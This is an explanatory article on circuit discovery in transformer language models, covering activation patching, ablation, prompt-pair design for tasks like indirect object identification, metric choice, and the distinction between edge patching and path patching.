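# Circuit discovery in language models by edge patching and path patching

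## What a circuit is and what patching measures

Circuit discovery is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A language model performs a very large number of operations to predict a single word, and most of them have little effect on any one behaviour. Circuit discovery looks for a circuit, the small set of internal units and connections that together produce one chosen behaviour. To find it, researchers run the model on one text, replace some of its internal signals with those it produced on a slightly different text, and measure how much the prediction changes. Each replacement is called a patch. Researchers hope that understanding how a model produces a behaviour will help people predict what it will do on unfamiliar inputs and repair it when it goes wrong.

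*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph, in which nodes are units of the model and edges carry information from one unit to another. The survey distinguishes circuits for a single prompt from circuits for a capability, which researchers define by a set of prompts that exercise it. Researchers developed most patching methods to study capabilities.

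### The residual stream and the graph it yields

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model. A series of layers then updates the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between token positions, while the MLP block transforms the information at each position separately. Each block reads from the stream and adds its result back in, rather than overwriting what is there. After the last layer, the model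 converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Write x₀ for the initial vectors, aₖ for the output of the attention block in layer k, and mₖ for the output of its MLP block. After n layers the stream is then

xₙ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where each aₖ is itself a sum with one term per head. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling that the model applies before each reading. Since the scale depends on everything in the stream at that moment, the sum is exact for the stream itself and only approximate for what a component takes from it.

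This additive form makes circuit analysis possible. The input to any component contains a separate term for every component before it, so a head in layer 9 can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote. Elhage and colleagues describe this with "virtual weights", the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights, which show how much the later layer reads of what the earlier one wrote. The computational graph of a transformer therefore has an edge from each component to every component in later layers and to the output.

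The size of that graph depends on what counts as a component. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. If every attention block and every MLP block is one node, the graph has 24 nodes and 276 edges. Splitting the attention blocks into heads gives 144 heads and 9,504 head-to-head edges, not counting the MLP blocks. Each head also has three separate inputs. Its query and keys together determine which positions it attends to, and its values determine what it moves from there. Treating these inputs as separate receivers triples the number of head-to-head edges to 28,512.

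Neurons, the single numbers inside a block, give an even finer graph, but *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with using them. One can test every neuron individually, but testing every group is impractical because n neurons form 2ⁿ groups. Human-readable concepts also often lie along directions that mix many neurons, and finding those directions takes an extra tool, such as a trained classifier. Heads and MLP blocks became the usual units largely as a compromise, because they are few enough to test and are already defined by the model's architecture, though what happens inside each of them still has to be explained.

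### A running example

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). It suits this kind of study because a short procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. A correct prediction alone doesn't show whether the model does anything like this.

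Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from templates, sentence frames with slots for names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong name by 3.56 on average, and the right name had an average probability of 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", but the probability of the right name also depends on the logits of all the other words that could follow "gave a drink to".

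Most circuit work measures the logit difference between the correct name and the wrong one. A component that makes both names more likely raises both logits and leaves the difference unchanged, so the measure isolates the choice between Mary and John. It also suits the additive residual stream, because a component's output adds a roughly fixed amount to the difference, while the same output can change a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference for these reasons, but warn that it also rises when the wrong name's logit falls, which can happen when a patch simply damages the model. It is therefore worth checking the two logits separately before attributing a role to a component.

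### Three runs of the model

Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it had on another prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. In the first, the experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt, such as the sentence above, and stores every component's output. The second run uses a counterfactual prompt, which many papers call the corrupted prompt. For IOI, it can be the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary", so that the right completion becomes "John". The third run repeats the counterfactual prompt, but the experimenter overwrites the output of the component under test with its stored clean value. Everything downstream is then computed from the altered stream.

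The score for the component is the share of the clean behaviour that the patch brings back:

(LD patched − LD counterfactual) / (LD clean − LD counterfactual)

where LD is the logit difference, always taken as Mary minus John. With invented numbers: if LD is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the counterfactual, and patching one head lifts it from −3.5 to −1.4, the head scores 2.1 out of 7, or 0.3. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing and a score of 1 that it restored the clean behaviour in full. Repeating the third run for each of the 144 heads gives a map of the model for this one pair of prompts, and averaging over many pairs smooths out the accidents of particular names.

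The procedure has changed little since. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) patches whole groups of token positions at selected layers, but it uses the same clean, corrupted and patched runs. It excludes pairs of prompts that differ in their number of tokens, because each value must be patched into the same position it came from, and positions in prompts of unequal length don't match one to one.

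A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. Both IOI sentences are in English, mention a store and need a name as the next word, so a head that handles any of these features has nearly the same output in both runs, and patching it has little effect. Its low score is not evidence that the model would work without it.

### Noising and denoising

The three runs above insert clean values into a counterfactual run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. They call the reverse noising, where one inserts counterfactual values into a clean run to see what breaks. The two methods are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether a component's clean output is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether that output is necessary to maintain it.

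Suppose component C produces the right answer only if A and B both supply their clean signals. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising only one does not restore it, because the other still has its counterfactual value. Now suppose C needs only one of the two signals. Denoising either one restores the answer, but noising one does no harm while the other is intact, so a researcher who noises one component at a time will miss both. Real models contain both arrangements, the first when a head depends on an earlier head and the second when heads duplicate one another's work.

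Denoising can also miss parts of a circuit, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both input words, but denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's stored value comes from a clean run, so it already contains the head's contribution, and restoring it makes the head unnecessary. A successful denoising patch therefore finds a set of components through which all the needed information passes, but it may leave everything upstream of them undetected.

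### Total, direct and indirect effects

The statistics of cause and effect has exact terms for what a patch measures. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied these terms to language models and illustrated them with an example from medicine. A drug acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin, called the mediator, also acts on the disease. The drug's total effect includes both routes. Its direct effect is the effect it would have if patients took only as much aspirin as they would have without the drug. Its indirect effect is the effect of the change in aspirin use alone.

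In a language model the change of prompt takes the place of the drug and an internal component takes the place of the aspirin. Let x be the original prompt, x′ the altered one, z(x) the component's output on x, and Y(x, z) the measured behaviour when the prompt is x and the component's output is z. Then:

- total effect = Y(x′, z(x′)) − Y(x, z(x))
- direct effect = Y(x′, z(x)) − Y(x, z(x))
- indirect effect = Y(x, z(x′)) − Y(x, z(x))

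The last line is a noising patch, with x as the clean prompt and x′ as the counterfactual. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in several models, chiefly GPT-2, and measured the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". The ratio was about 0.14 after "The nurse said that" and about 13.1 with "man" in place of "nurse". They define an effect as the change in the ratio divided by its starting value, so the total effect of this one-word change is roughly 92.6. They tested neurons and heads as mediators and found much of the indirect effect in relatively few of them. They also note that a model can process the same sentence under any number of interventions, whereas in medicine nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

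Circuit research also divides effects into total, direct and indirect, but it treats a component rather than the prompt as the cause, which can confuse readers who move between papers. The component's total effect is everything that changes when one patches it and lets the rest of the model respond. The same noising patch therefore measures both the component's total effect and the prompt's indirect effect through that component. The component's direct effect is the part that reaches the output without passing through other chosen components, and its indirect effect is the part that passes through them. Wang and colleagues chose the other attention heads, so in their experiments a signal that travels from a head to the output through an MLP block still counts as direct.

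### Ablation

Ablation removes what a component contributes. It differs from the patches above only in the value inserted.

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as if it were a constant, so zeroing it can disturb computations unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy in practice and preferred mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts. Averaging erases whatever varies across the set, such as which name a head is passing along, and preserves whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would keep the information that a repetition has occurred, which is half the solution. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences of the same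 form with three unrelated names.

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with its value on another prompt. When that prompt is a matched counterfactual, this is the same as noising. Heimersheim and Nanda generally favour it over the other two kinds of ablation. It lets the experimenter choose which information to remove, and it tends to keep the model closer to its ordinary states. Experimenters can also use any of the three to test a finished circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit.

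### What patching a whole component leaves open

Zhang and Nanda tried to recover the IOI circuit by activation patching alone, patching one head at a time on 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. Every head they detected belonged to the circuit that Wang's group had found. But when they measured effects by logit difference, they detected only one of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. They concluded that finding the full circuit had required both extensive manual inspection and a more selective kind of patching.

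Even when activation patching detects a head, it gives a single score for all of the head's routes to the output together. In GPT-2 small, whose layers run from 0 to 11, a head in layer 7 adds its output to the residual stream. Forty-eight later heads read from that stream, each through three inputs, as do five MLP blocks and the final conversion to logits. A large effect shows that something in the head's output matters to at least some of these components, but not which ones.

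Heimersheim and Nanda give a minimal example of two mechanisms that activation patching cannot distinguish. In one model, component A influences the output C only through B. In another, A influences C directly, while B also reads from A and boosts or dampens the result. Patching A changes what B receives in both models, so to tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the direct signal from A to C while keeping the signal from A to B at its original value.

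## Writing the prompt templates

To change the signal from A to C while holding the signal from A to B fixed, an experimenter needs a replacement value from a second prompt. How the two prompts differ affects what the experiment can find. Circuit researchers usually write templates and have a program fill the slots, rather than writing each pair individually, because ordinary text rarely meets the requirements for patching.

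The two prompts should differ only in the information under study, and a template lets a researcher change one slot while keeping the rest of the sentence fixed. Each prompt also needs a right answer and a comparable wrong one so that a program can score the completions, because a sweep over a model's components produces thousands of them, too many to grade by hand. In a template, the answer is the word that fills a given slot. Templates also make it easy to align token positions, since the researcher can choose words of equal token length for each slot.

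This regularity limits how widely the results apply. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines a behaviour partly by the choice of prompts, because an explanation that is accurate on one set of prompts may fail on another.

### The IOI templates

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates for the IOI task. One of them reads "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", where the model has to supply the final [A]. A program drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Each of these words was one token long. Even with the place and object fixed, each template yields 9,900 prompts with known answers, one for each ordered pair of different names.

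Each template also had a version with the first two names in the opposite order. If the right name always came first, a model could succeed by repeating the first name in the sentence, and a head that did only this would look like part of the solution. When both orders are equally common, such a head helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half, so its contribution to the average logit difference is close to zero.

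Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", both as counterfactuals and to compute the averages for mean ablation. A name still has to come next, but nothing in the sentence singles out one person as the recipient.

The researchers took each average within a single template. The fifth token is a name in "Then, Mary and John went" but a verb in "After Mary and John went". An average over both templates would blend a head's outputs at names and verbs, and inserting it would disturb the model's handling of both grammar and names. Each position has the same grammatical role throughout a template, so an average within one template preserves that role.

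### What each counterfactual can expose

A narrower counterfactual changes only which name occurs twice: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Zhang and Nanda used this contrast in the IOI experiments described above. Because of its wording, patching with it misses some parts of the circuit.

The two sentences are identical up to the comma. GPT-2's vector at any position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so every component has the same output at the first nine tokens in both runs, and patching it there does nothing. But some heads in the IOI circuit act within these tokens. At the token just after John's first mention, they record which word came before. The narrow contrast misses this step, which the three-name contrast can reveal because its names differ from the second token onwards.

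Both sentences in the narrow pair also contain a repeated name. A component that detected only that a name was repeated would have the same output in each, so patching it would have no effect. Using three unrelated names removes the repetition, so patching such a component would then have an effect.

The three-name contrast changes who the people are, whether a name recurs, and where it first appears all at once, so a large patching effect could come from any of these changes. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise using prompts with small differences when searching for components, to narrow down what each one tracks, and prompts with broad differences when testing a finished circuit, because every relevant piece of information should vary in that test.

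Even the narrow contrast changes both the repeated name and the position of its first mention. The clean sentence repeats John, the second name mentioned, while the counterfactual repeats Mary, the first. Wang and colleagues tested whether four heads, which they call S-Inhibition heads, pass on the identity of the repeated name, the position of its first mention, or both. These heads steer later name-copying heads away from the repeated name. The researchers took the heads' outputs from sentences that varied name and position independently, and patched them into ordinary IOI runs. The table gives the average results, with an example of each kind of sentence for the clean prompt "Mary and John … John".

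| Names in the sentence supplying the heads' output | Repeated name | Place of its first mention | Logit difference after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | original | original | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | unrelated | original | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | swapped | original | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | original | swapped | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob | unrelated | swapped | −1.96 |
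| Mary and John … Mary | swapped | swapped | −3.16 |

Swapping only the place lowers the logit difference by 4.54, while swapping only the name lowers it by 1.78. Wang and colleagues approximate all six values by 2.31 × *place* + 0.99 × *name*, where each variable is 1 for the original and −1 for the swapped version, and *name* is 0 for an unrelated name. The average error is 7% of the clean logit difference. On its own, the narrow contrast between the first and last rows would show a drop of 6.71, but not how much of it comes from each signal.

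Wang and colleagues also patched in the heads' output from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between the two mentions of the repeated name. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. The heads therefore seem to pass on the distance back to the first mention rather than its absolute position in the sentence.

The choice of which words to change affects whether patching finds even the most prominent heads. Patching with the narrow contrast had found only one of the three main name-copying heads. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the first two names with random names or added noise to them, almost every combination of method and measure found all three. They suggest that changing the names' identities while fixing their positions highlights where the model processes identities. They advise trying several choices, since a head missed under one contrast may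 appear under another.

### Noise or another word

Researchers can add random noise to the vectors of the important words instead of looking for a matching word. The noise removes the relevant information, but also a lot of other information.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues demonstrated the difference with the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N ran from 0 to 100. The hyphen suggests a range, and GPT-2 tends to continue with a number somewhat larger than N, often a round one. To find which heads use the value of N, they replaced each head's output in turn with its output from a run where N was corrupted by noise or replaced by another number, and compared the model's predictions before and after.

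In GPT-2 small, more heads appeared important under noise than with another number. Two of these were heads 5.6 (layer 5, head 6) and 6.1 (layer 6, head 1). The model normally assigns a probability of 88.1% to the next token being a number. Replacing the output of head 5.6 changed this to 82.5% under noise and 88.0% with another number. For head 6.1, the probabilities were 83.9% and 88.3%. Replacing the outputs of all the heads together lowered the probability to 26.9% under noise but left it at 88.1% with another number.

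Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tentatively suggest that the two heads help the model recognise that the word before the hyphen is a number. Exchanging 40 and 70 preserves that information, since both are numbers. Noise therefore tests whether a head depends on anything about the word, while exchanging numbers tests whether it depends on the value. Head 5.6 still has some effect in the second test because the exchange slightly shifts which number the model predicts. The researchers also acknowledge that without knowing the true mechanism, nobody can say for certain which method is more accurate.

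Zhang and Nanda's more serious objection to noise is that it may stop the model's mechanisms from working normally. They scored IOI heads by the probability of the right name and looked for 13 heads from five main groups in the known circuit. Replacing a name and adding noise each detected six of them, but not the same six. Noise also made head 0.10 appear to harm the prediction, although earlier evidence showed that the head helps by attending to the first mention of the repeated name. With noise added, the head largely stopped attending to that mention.

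The attention of the name-copying heads also changed. On clean prompts, they directed an average of 58% of their attention to the correct name. Replacing the repeated name preserved this pattern with the two names' roles reversed, but noise left 26% on one name and 21% on the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the values of the S-Inhibition heads, they recovered all of the clean logit difference under name replacement but only about half under noise, so noise had evidently disrupted something that restoring these heads alone could not fix.

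Noise and replacement also gave different results on factual recall. On 145 pairs such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", patching groups of adjacent MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL produced a peak in the early-middle layers that was two to five times higher under noise than under replacement. But replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model. Zhang and Nanda prefer replacement wherever a suitable word exists, because both prompts are then of a kind the model handles normally. Noise can still be used when no comparable word has the same number of tokens.

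### Balancing out unwanted heuristics

A model can score the right answer higher for reasons unrelated to the task. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the prompt "Which animal is bigger, [animal1] or [animal2]? The answer is:". A researcher using it to find where the model stores facts about animals may also pick up components that raise the scores of common words, because these affect the logit difference too.

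They fix this by adding the same prompts with "smaller" in place of "bigger". Suppose a component raises the logit of "dog" by 1 because the word is common. For a dog and a mouse, this adds 1 to the logit difference when the question is which animal is bigger and subtracts 1 when it is which is smaller, so the average contribution is 0. A component that helps the model compare their sizes favours the right answer in both cases, so its contribution doesn't average to 0. Adding prompts with the animals in reverse order likewise cancels any preference for the more recent word.

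The cancellation works only if the researcher averages first and measures the change afterwards. If the researcher instead took the size of the change on each prompt and then averaged, the word-frequency component would score 1, because it alters both predictions. But averaging first can hide errors. An incomplete account of the model that does too well on half the prompts and too badly on the rest can seem to reproduce the behaviour perfectly. Balanced prompts are therefore a poor final check on a mechanism, though they help isolate it. For this reason, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generally recommend measures in which such errors can't cancel.

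### Choosing the measure

The best measure depends partly on the contrast between the clean and counterfactual prompts. With the narrow IOI counterfactual, the model starts with a strong preference for the wrong name, say a logit difference of −3.5, against 3.5 on the clean prompt. A patch that damages the model and makes both names equally likely brings the difference to 0. That scores 0.5 on the scale from counterfactual to clean behaviour, as though the patch had restored half of the mechanism. If the counterfactual uses three unrelated names instead, neither Mary nor John appears in it and the logit difference starts near 0, so the same damage would score almost nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to inspect the two logits separately therefore matters most when the model strongly prefers a wrong answer on the counterfactual.

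Measuring probability can also miss harmful heads, the heads in the IOI circuit that lower the score of the right name, as Zhang and Nanda show. In their narrow counterfactual, the original right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Their threshold for detecting a harmful head was a fall of 0.027, nearly all of that probability. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected, though it was detected using logit difference. With three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and measuring probability missed both of the harmful heads that could still be detected using logit difference.

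The measure can also change where in a sentence the important processing seems to happen. In the factual-recall experiment, Zhang and Nanda compared the effects at the last token of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower" with those at its middle tokens. Under replacement, the last token's total effect was 4.33 times as large by probability and 1.22 times as large by logit difference. Under noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so which part of the subject had the larger effect depended on the measure.

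Both measures need a chosen answer, which the number experiment lacks because many continuations are reasonable. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence there, which compares the model's whole set of predictions before and after a patch. If P(w) is the original probability of word w and Q(w) its probability after the patch, the divergence is

Σ P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w))

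with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 when the patch changes nothing, and it rises whether the patch helps or harms the right answer, so harmful components cannot offset helpful ones.

The breadth of KL divergence is a drawback when the behaviour is a specific choice. Patching a head that raises the scores of all names equally changes the probability that the next word is a name, so it affects KL divergence but not logit difference. Logit difference is therefore better for contrasting known answers, though KL divergence suits questions about the model's predictions as a whole.

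A score also depends on its baseline. Many studies use the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, and report what share of the increase from full corruption a proposed circuit avoids. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that this share can make a poor circuit look good. Suppose the full model has a loss of 0.1, the fully corrupted model is confidently wrong with a loss of 10, and the circuit has a loss of 1.1. The circuit avoids about 90% of the increase, but a coin flip between two answers would have a loss of 0.69, lower than the circuit's. They suggest using such a guess as the baseline instead of the confidently wrong prediction.

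Heimersheim and Nanda calculate several measures for the same experiment, which takes little extra work once the model has run. They trust logit difference most when the measures disagree. They argue that measures that only record whether the right answer comes first are poor guides during a search, because several components may each contribute substantially while only one pushes the answer past the threshold. Such measures are better for checking whether a finished circuit still gives the right answer.

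### Prompts of unequal length

Strict templates keep token positions aligned across prompts by excluding most ordinary text. A common alternative ignores position and adds up each edge's effects across the whole prompt. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) identify two errors this can produce. An edge that helps at one position and harms at another can score near zero. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one that is crucial at a single position.

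The first error, cancellation between positions, changed the ranking of edges on IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. Among the top 1% of edges, rankings with and without cancellation differed by 17.1%. Rankings made with the same method on different samples of prompts differed by only 3.9%, so chance alone doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Keeping positions separate requires a way to match them across prompts. The IOI researchers did this by hand, using five single-token roles common to all their templates: the right name, the first mention of the wrong name, the word after it, the second mention, and the end of the prompt. Haklay and colleagues generalise this with a schema that divides every prompt into labelled spans, which may contain different numbers of tokens. For example, a span labelled "subject" could contain "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and the longer "Black Plague" in another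 prompt.

The method first estimates the effect of every edge between individual tokens. It then adds the effects of all edges from one span to another and averages the totals across prompts. This produces one shared graph in which each span is a single position, and the researchers select the circuit from that graph. To test the circuit on a prompt, they expand each selected edge into all the token-level edges it stands for.

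Span boundaries matter because effects of opposite sign can still cancel inside a span, and a span that is too broad forces the circuit to treat dissimilar tokens alike. In the year-completion task, a valid answer is a later year in the same century, so the first two digits of the starting year determine the answer's century and the last two set a lower bound on its final digits.

Haklay and colleagues had a language model write the schemas. It proposed three versions from different samples of the prompts, combined them into one, and labelled the spans in each prompt. The schema had to fit at least 80% of the sampled prompts. The researchers accepted a complete labelling only if, in at least 90% of the prompts, every token was in exactly one span and the spans were in the right order. Of the three models they tried (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o), only Claude 3.5 Sonnet met these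 requirements.

The language model based its first schemas only on the text itself. For the year task, it put all four digits of the starting year into one span. The researchers then gave it a mask showing which tokens most affected the predictions of the model under study, calculated from the gradient of that model's output. With the mask, the language model separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-written schema did.

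In tests on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, circuits based on the masked schemas were about as faithful as those based on human-designed schemas. They were slightly better on the IOI task in Llama-3-8B, perhaps because people had designed their schema around what they knew of GPT-2 small. Using masked schemas removes much of the work of aligning prompts, but only for prompts that already share a structure. Automatic checks can reject a labelling that skips a token or puts the spans out of order, but they cannot detect a word assigned to the wrong span when every token is labelled and the spans are in order.

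All prompts must also have the same spans in the same order. Information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so reversing two spans reverses the possible edges between them. If a schema labels the IOI names by role, prompts that put the correct name first need a different graph from those that put it second. Text in which speakers or facts appear in varying order would need several schemas, each with a separate analysis.

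Schemas do not determine which counterfactual to use, either. Haklay and colleagues also studied gender bias with sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by a request to name the person the pronoun refers to. Changing the pronoun, the professions or their order would each favour different components. Instead of choosing one of these changes, the researchers used averages over four types of prompt, which varied the pronoun and whether the right answer matched the stereotype.

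### Building pairs from existing data

Most tasks beyond the standard examples have no ready-made matching counterfactuals. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main practical reason that circuit research has stayed with a small set of tasks. The paper's software library, CircuitKIT, builds prompt pairs from structured data, such as a table of questions and answers. The user writes a clean template and a counterfactual template with slots that refer to columns of the table, and the library fills the slots row by row.

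By default, it discards any pair whose two prompts differ in token length. It can instead add neutral tokens to the counterfactual, but Seth and colleagues favour discarding because misplaced tokens can create spurious effects. However, if longer names or less common words rarely have a match of equal length, discarding will leave them underrepresented in the remaining prompts.

When the data contain no counterfactual, CircuitKIT can generate one. It can swap a person or place for another of the same type, replace a word with a single-token alternative of the same part of speech, or reverse who does what to whom. It can also paraphrase a prompt or add an irrelevant sentence, but these changes are meant for testing a finished circuit's robustness. They leave the answer unchanged, so a search using them would have no difference in behaviour to trace, and the library warns the user about such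 pairs. For data without any usable counterfactual, it has search methods that need only clean prompts.

Before a search begins, the library can run eight basic checks on a dataset and grade it green, yellow or red. They include checks that the paired prompts have equal length, that each answer is a single token, that the model answers correctly often enough, and that the logit difference is large enough to study. These checks would catch many mechanical faults that otherwise appear only after a compute-intensive search, but they do not establish that the contrast between prompts isolates the information the researcher cares about. Both IOI counterfactuals described above could pass the checks and still expose different heads. The library automates much of the writing, but the user still has to decide what should differ between the paired prompts.

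### When no matched prompt exists

Sometimes a language has no suitable pair of prompts for a task. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, compared how models process English and Chinese, and noted that the circuit found by patching depends heavily on how the researcher defines the pairs. The IOI task presented little difficulty because both languages could express the same contrast between two names. The researchers used 15 templates, had ChatGPT translate the templates and names into Chinese, and asked native speakers to check the results.

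Their second task concerned tense. In English, the correct next word is "walked" after "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" and "walk" after "Yesterday I walked. Now I also". Each prompt has a right and a wrong verb form, and the other prompt is a natural counterfactual. Chinese verbs do not change form with tense, so the translated prompts both have the same correct next word. Without a wrong verb form to compare with the right one, there is no logit difference for a patch to alter.

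The researchers could still count how often the model ranked the expected verb first. On 62 verbs, Qwen2-0.5B-instruct did so for 58.06% of the English prompts and 25.81% of the Chinese ones. These figures measure only how well the model performs the task. Without a counterfactual, the researchers could not use patching to trace how the model performs the task in Chinese, so they compared the languages using a method that estimates each head's contribution within a single run. This method needs no matched pair, but they found that it tends to produce larger circuits with more general-purpose components.

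## Patching an edge and patching a path

With a matched pair of prompts, an experimenter can replace the signal that one component sends to another without changing what the sender passes to any other component. The residual stream makes this easy because each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs. To change what a head in layer 9 receives from a head in layer 2, the experimenter subtracts the layer 2 head's clean output from the layer 9 head's input and adds the layer 2 head's counterfactual output.

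Edge patching does this for one connection. Suppose component j computes its output zⱼ from the outputs of several earlier components, including i. On the clean prompt x, patching the edge from i to j gives

zⱼ = fⱼ(zᵢ(x′), all other inputs as on x)

where fⱼ is the function that j computes and x′ is the counterfactual prompt. The model then computes everything after j from the new zⱼ, while all other components that read directly from i still receive zᵢ(x).

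Path patching controls a change's whole route to the output, while edge patching controls only where the change enters the model. The experimenter chooses one or more paths, and each component on a chosen path passes its changed output only to the next component on that path. All other connections keep their original values.

### A small graph

Consider three components and an output:

A = x, B = 2A, C = B, output = A + B + C

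Let x be 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the counterfactual. The clean output is 3 + 6 + 6 = 15, and the counterfactual output is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The table shows the effect of inserting counterfactual values into the clean run.

| Patch | Output receives from A | From B | From C | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| Component A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | −10 |
| Edge A → output | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 | −2 |
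| Edge A → B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | −8 |
| Path A → B → output | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 | −4 |
| Path A → B → C → output | 3 | 6 | 2 | 11 | −4 |

Patching A changes both of its outgoing edges, whose separate effects of −2 and −8 add up to −10. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) states the general rule that patching a component is equivalent to patching every edge that leaves it. The edge from A to B lies on two paths. Patching it lowers B from 6 to 2, and both C and the output receive the new value, so the edge's effect of −8 is the sum of −4 along each path.

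An edge's effect is the sum of the effects of all the paths that use it, so edge scores are not separate shares of a behaviour. The effects of the five edges in the graph add up to −22, more than twice the effect of patching A. The path through B and C has three edges, so the total counts its effect of −4 three times. Path effects can also cancel. If C were −B instead of B, the two paths through B would change the output by −4 and +4, and patching the edge from A to B would leave the output unchanged.

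A list of edges also can't always specify which routes the model uses. Suppose two early heads both send information to an MLP block, and two later heads both read from it. If the first early head matters only for one later head and the second only for the other, a set of paths can include just those two routes. A circuit of edges must include all four connections, which also permit the two crossed routes that the model does not use for the task.

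The effect of a patch also depends on where one measures it. In a similar three-component example, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes an edge patch as isolating the sender's direct effect on the receiver. In the graph above, A's direct effect on B is −4, but the same patch changes the output by −8 because B's new value reaches the output twice. Circuit researchers usually measure at the output, so their scores for an edge combine the sender's effect on the receiver with the receiver's effect on the output.

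The sums in this example are exact because the graph only adds and multiplies by constants. If the output were A + B × C instead, it would be 39 on the clean prompt and 5 on the counterfactual. Patching either path through B alone would then change the output by −24, but patching the edge from A to B would change it by −32 rather than by the sum of the two path effects, −48. The difference of +16 comes from an interaction between the two paths. Attention and MLP blocks multiply signals and apply nonlinear functions to them in many places, so in a real model the sum over paths is an approximation.

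### Inconsistent names

Researchers use "path patching" for several different operations. Barez and colleagues use it for replacing the signal on a single edge, and Heimersheim and Nanda use it for a patch that affects only one target component. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) uses "iterative path patching" for testing edges one at a time and removing those the task does not need. All of these are edge patching in the sense defined above. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes edge patching as activation patching applied to an edge.

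Other authors use "path" to mean a longer route. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes path patching as confining an intervention to a specific path, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues allow any number of paths from the input to the output. Wang and colleagues introduced the term "path patching" for a method that patches a bundle of paths between a sender and one or more receivers. The bundle includes every route that avoids other attention heads, so it often covers more than one edge.

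These differences matter when comparing scores. In the small graph, "the effect of A through B" can mean −8, from patching an edge, or −4, from patching one of the two paths. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know which component sends the changed signal, which receives it, and which components in between keep their original values.

### The four runs

Wang and colleagues measure the effect of a sender on a receiver in four runs of the model:

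1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store every component's output.
2. Do the same on the clean prompt.
3. Run the clean prompt again, with the sender's output set to its counterfactual value and every other attention head frozen at its clean output. MLP blocks and layer normalisation recompute as usual. Record the input that the receiver would get.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, replace the receiver's input with the recorded one, and let everything that follows recompute, including other heads.

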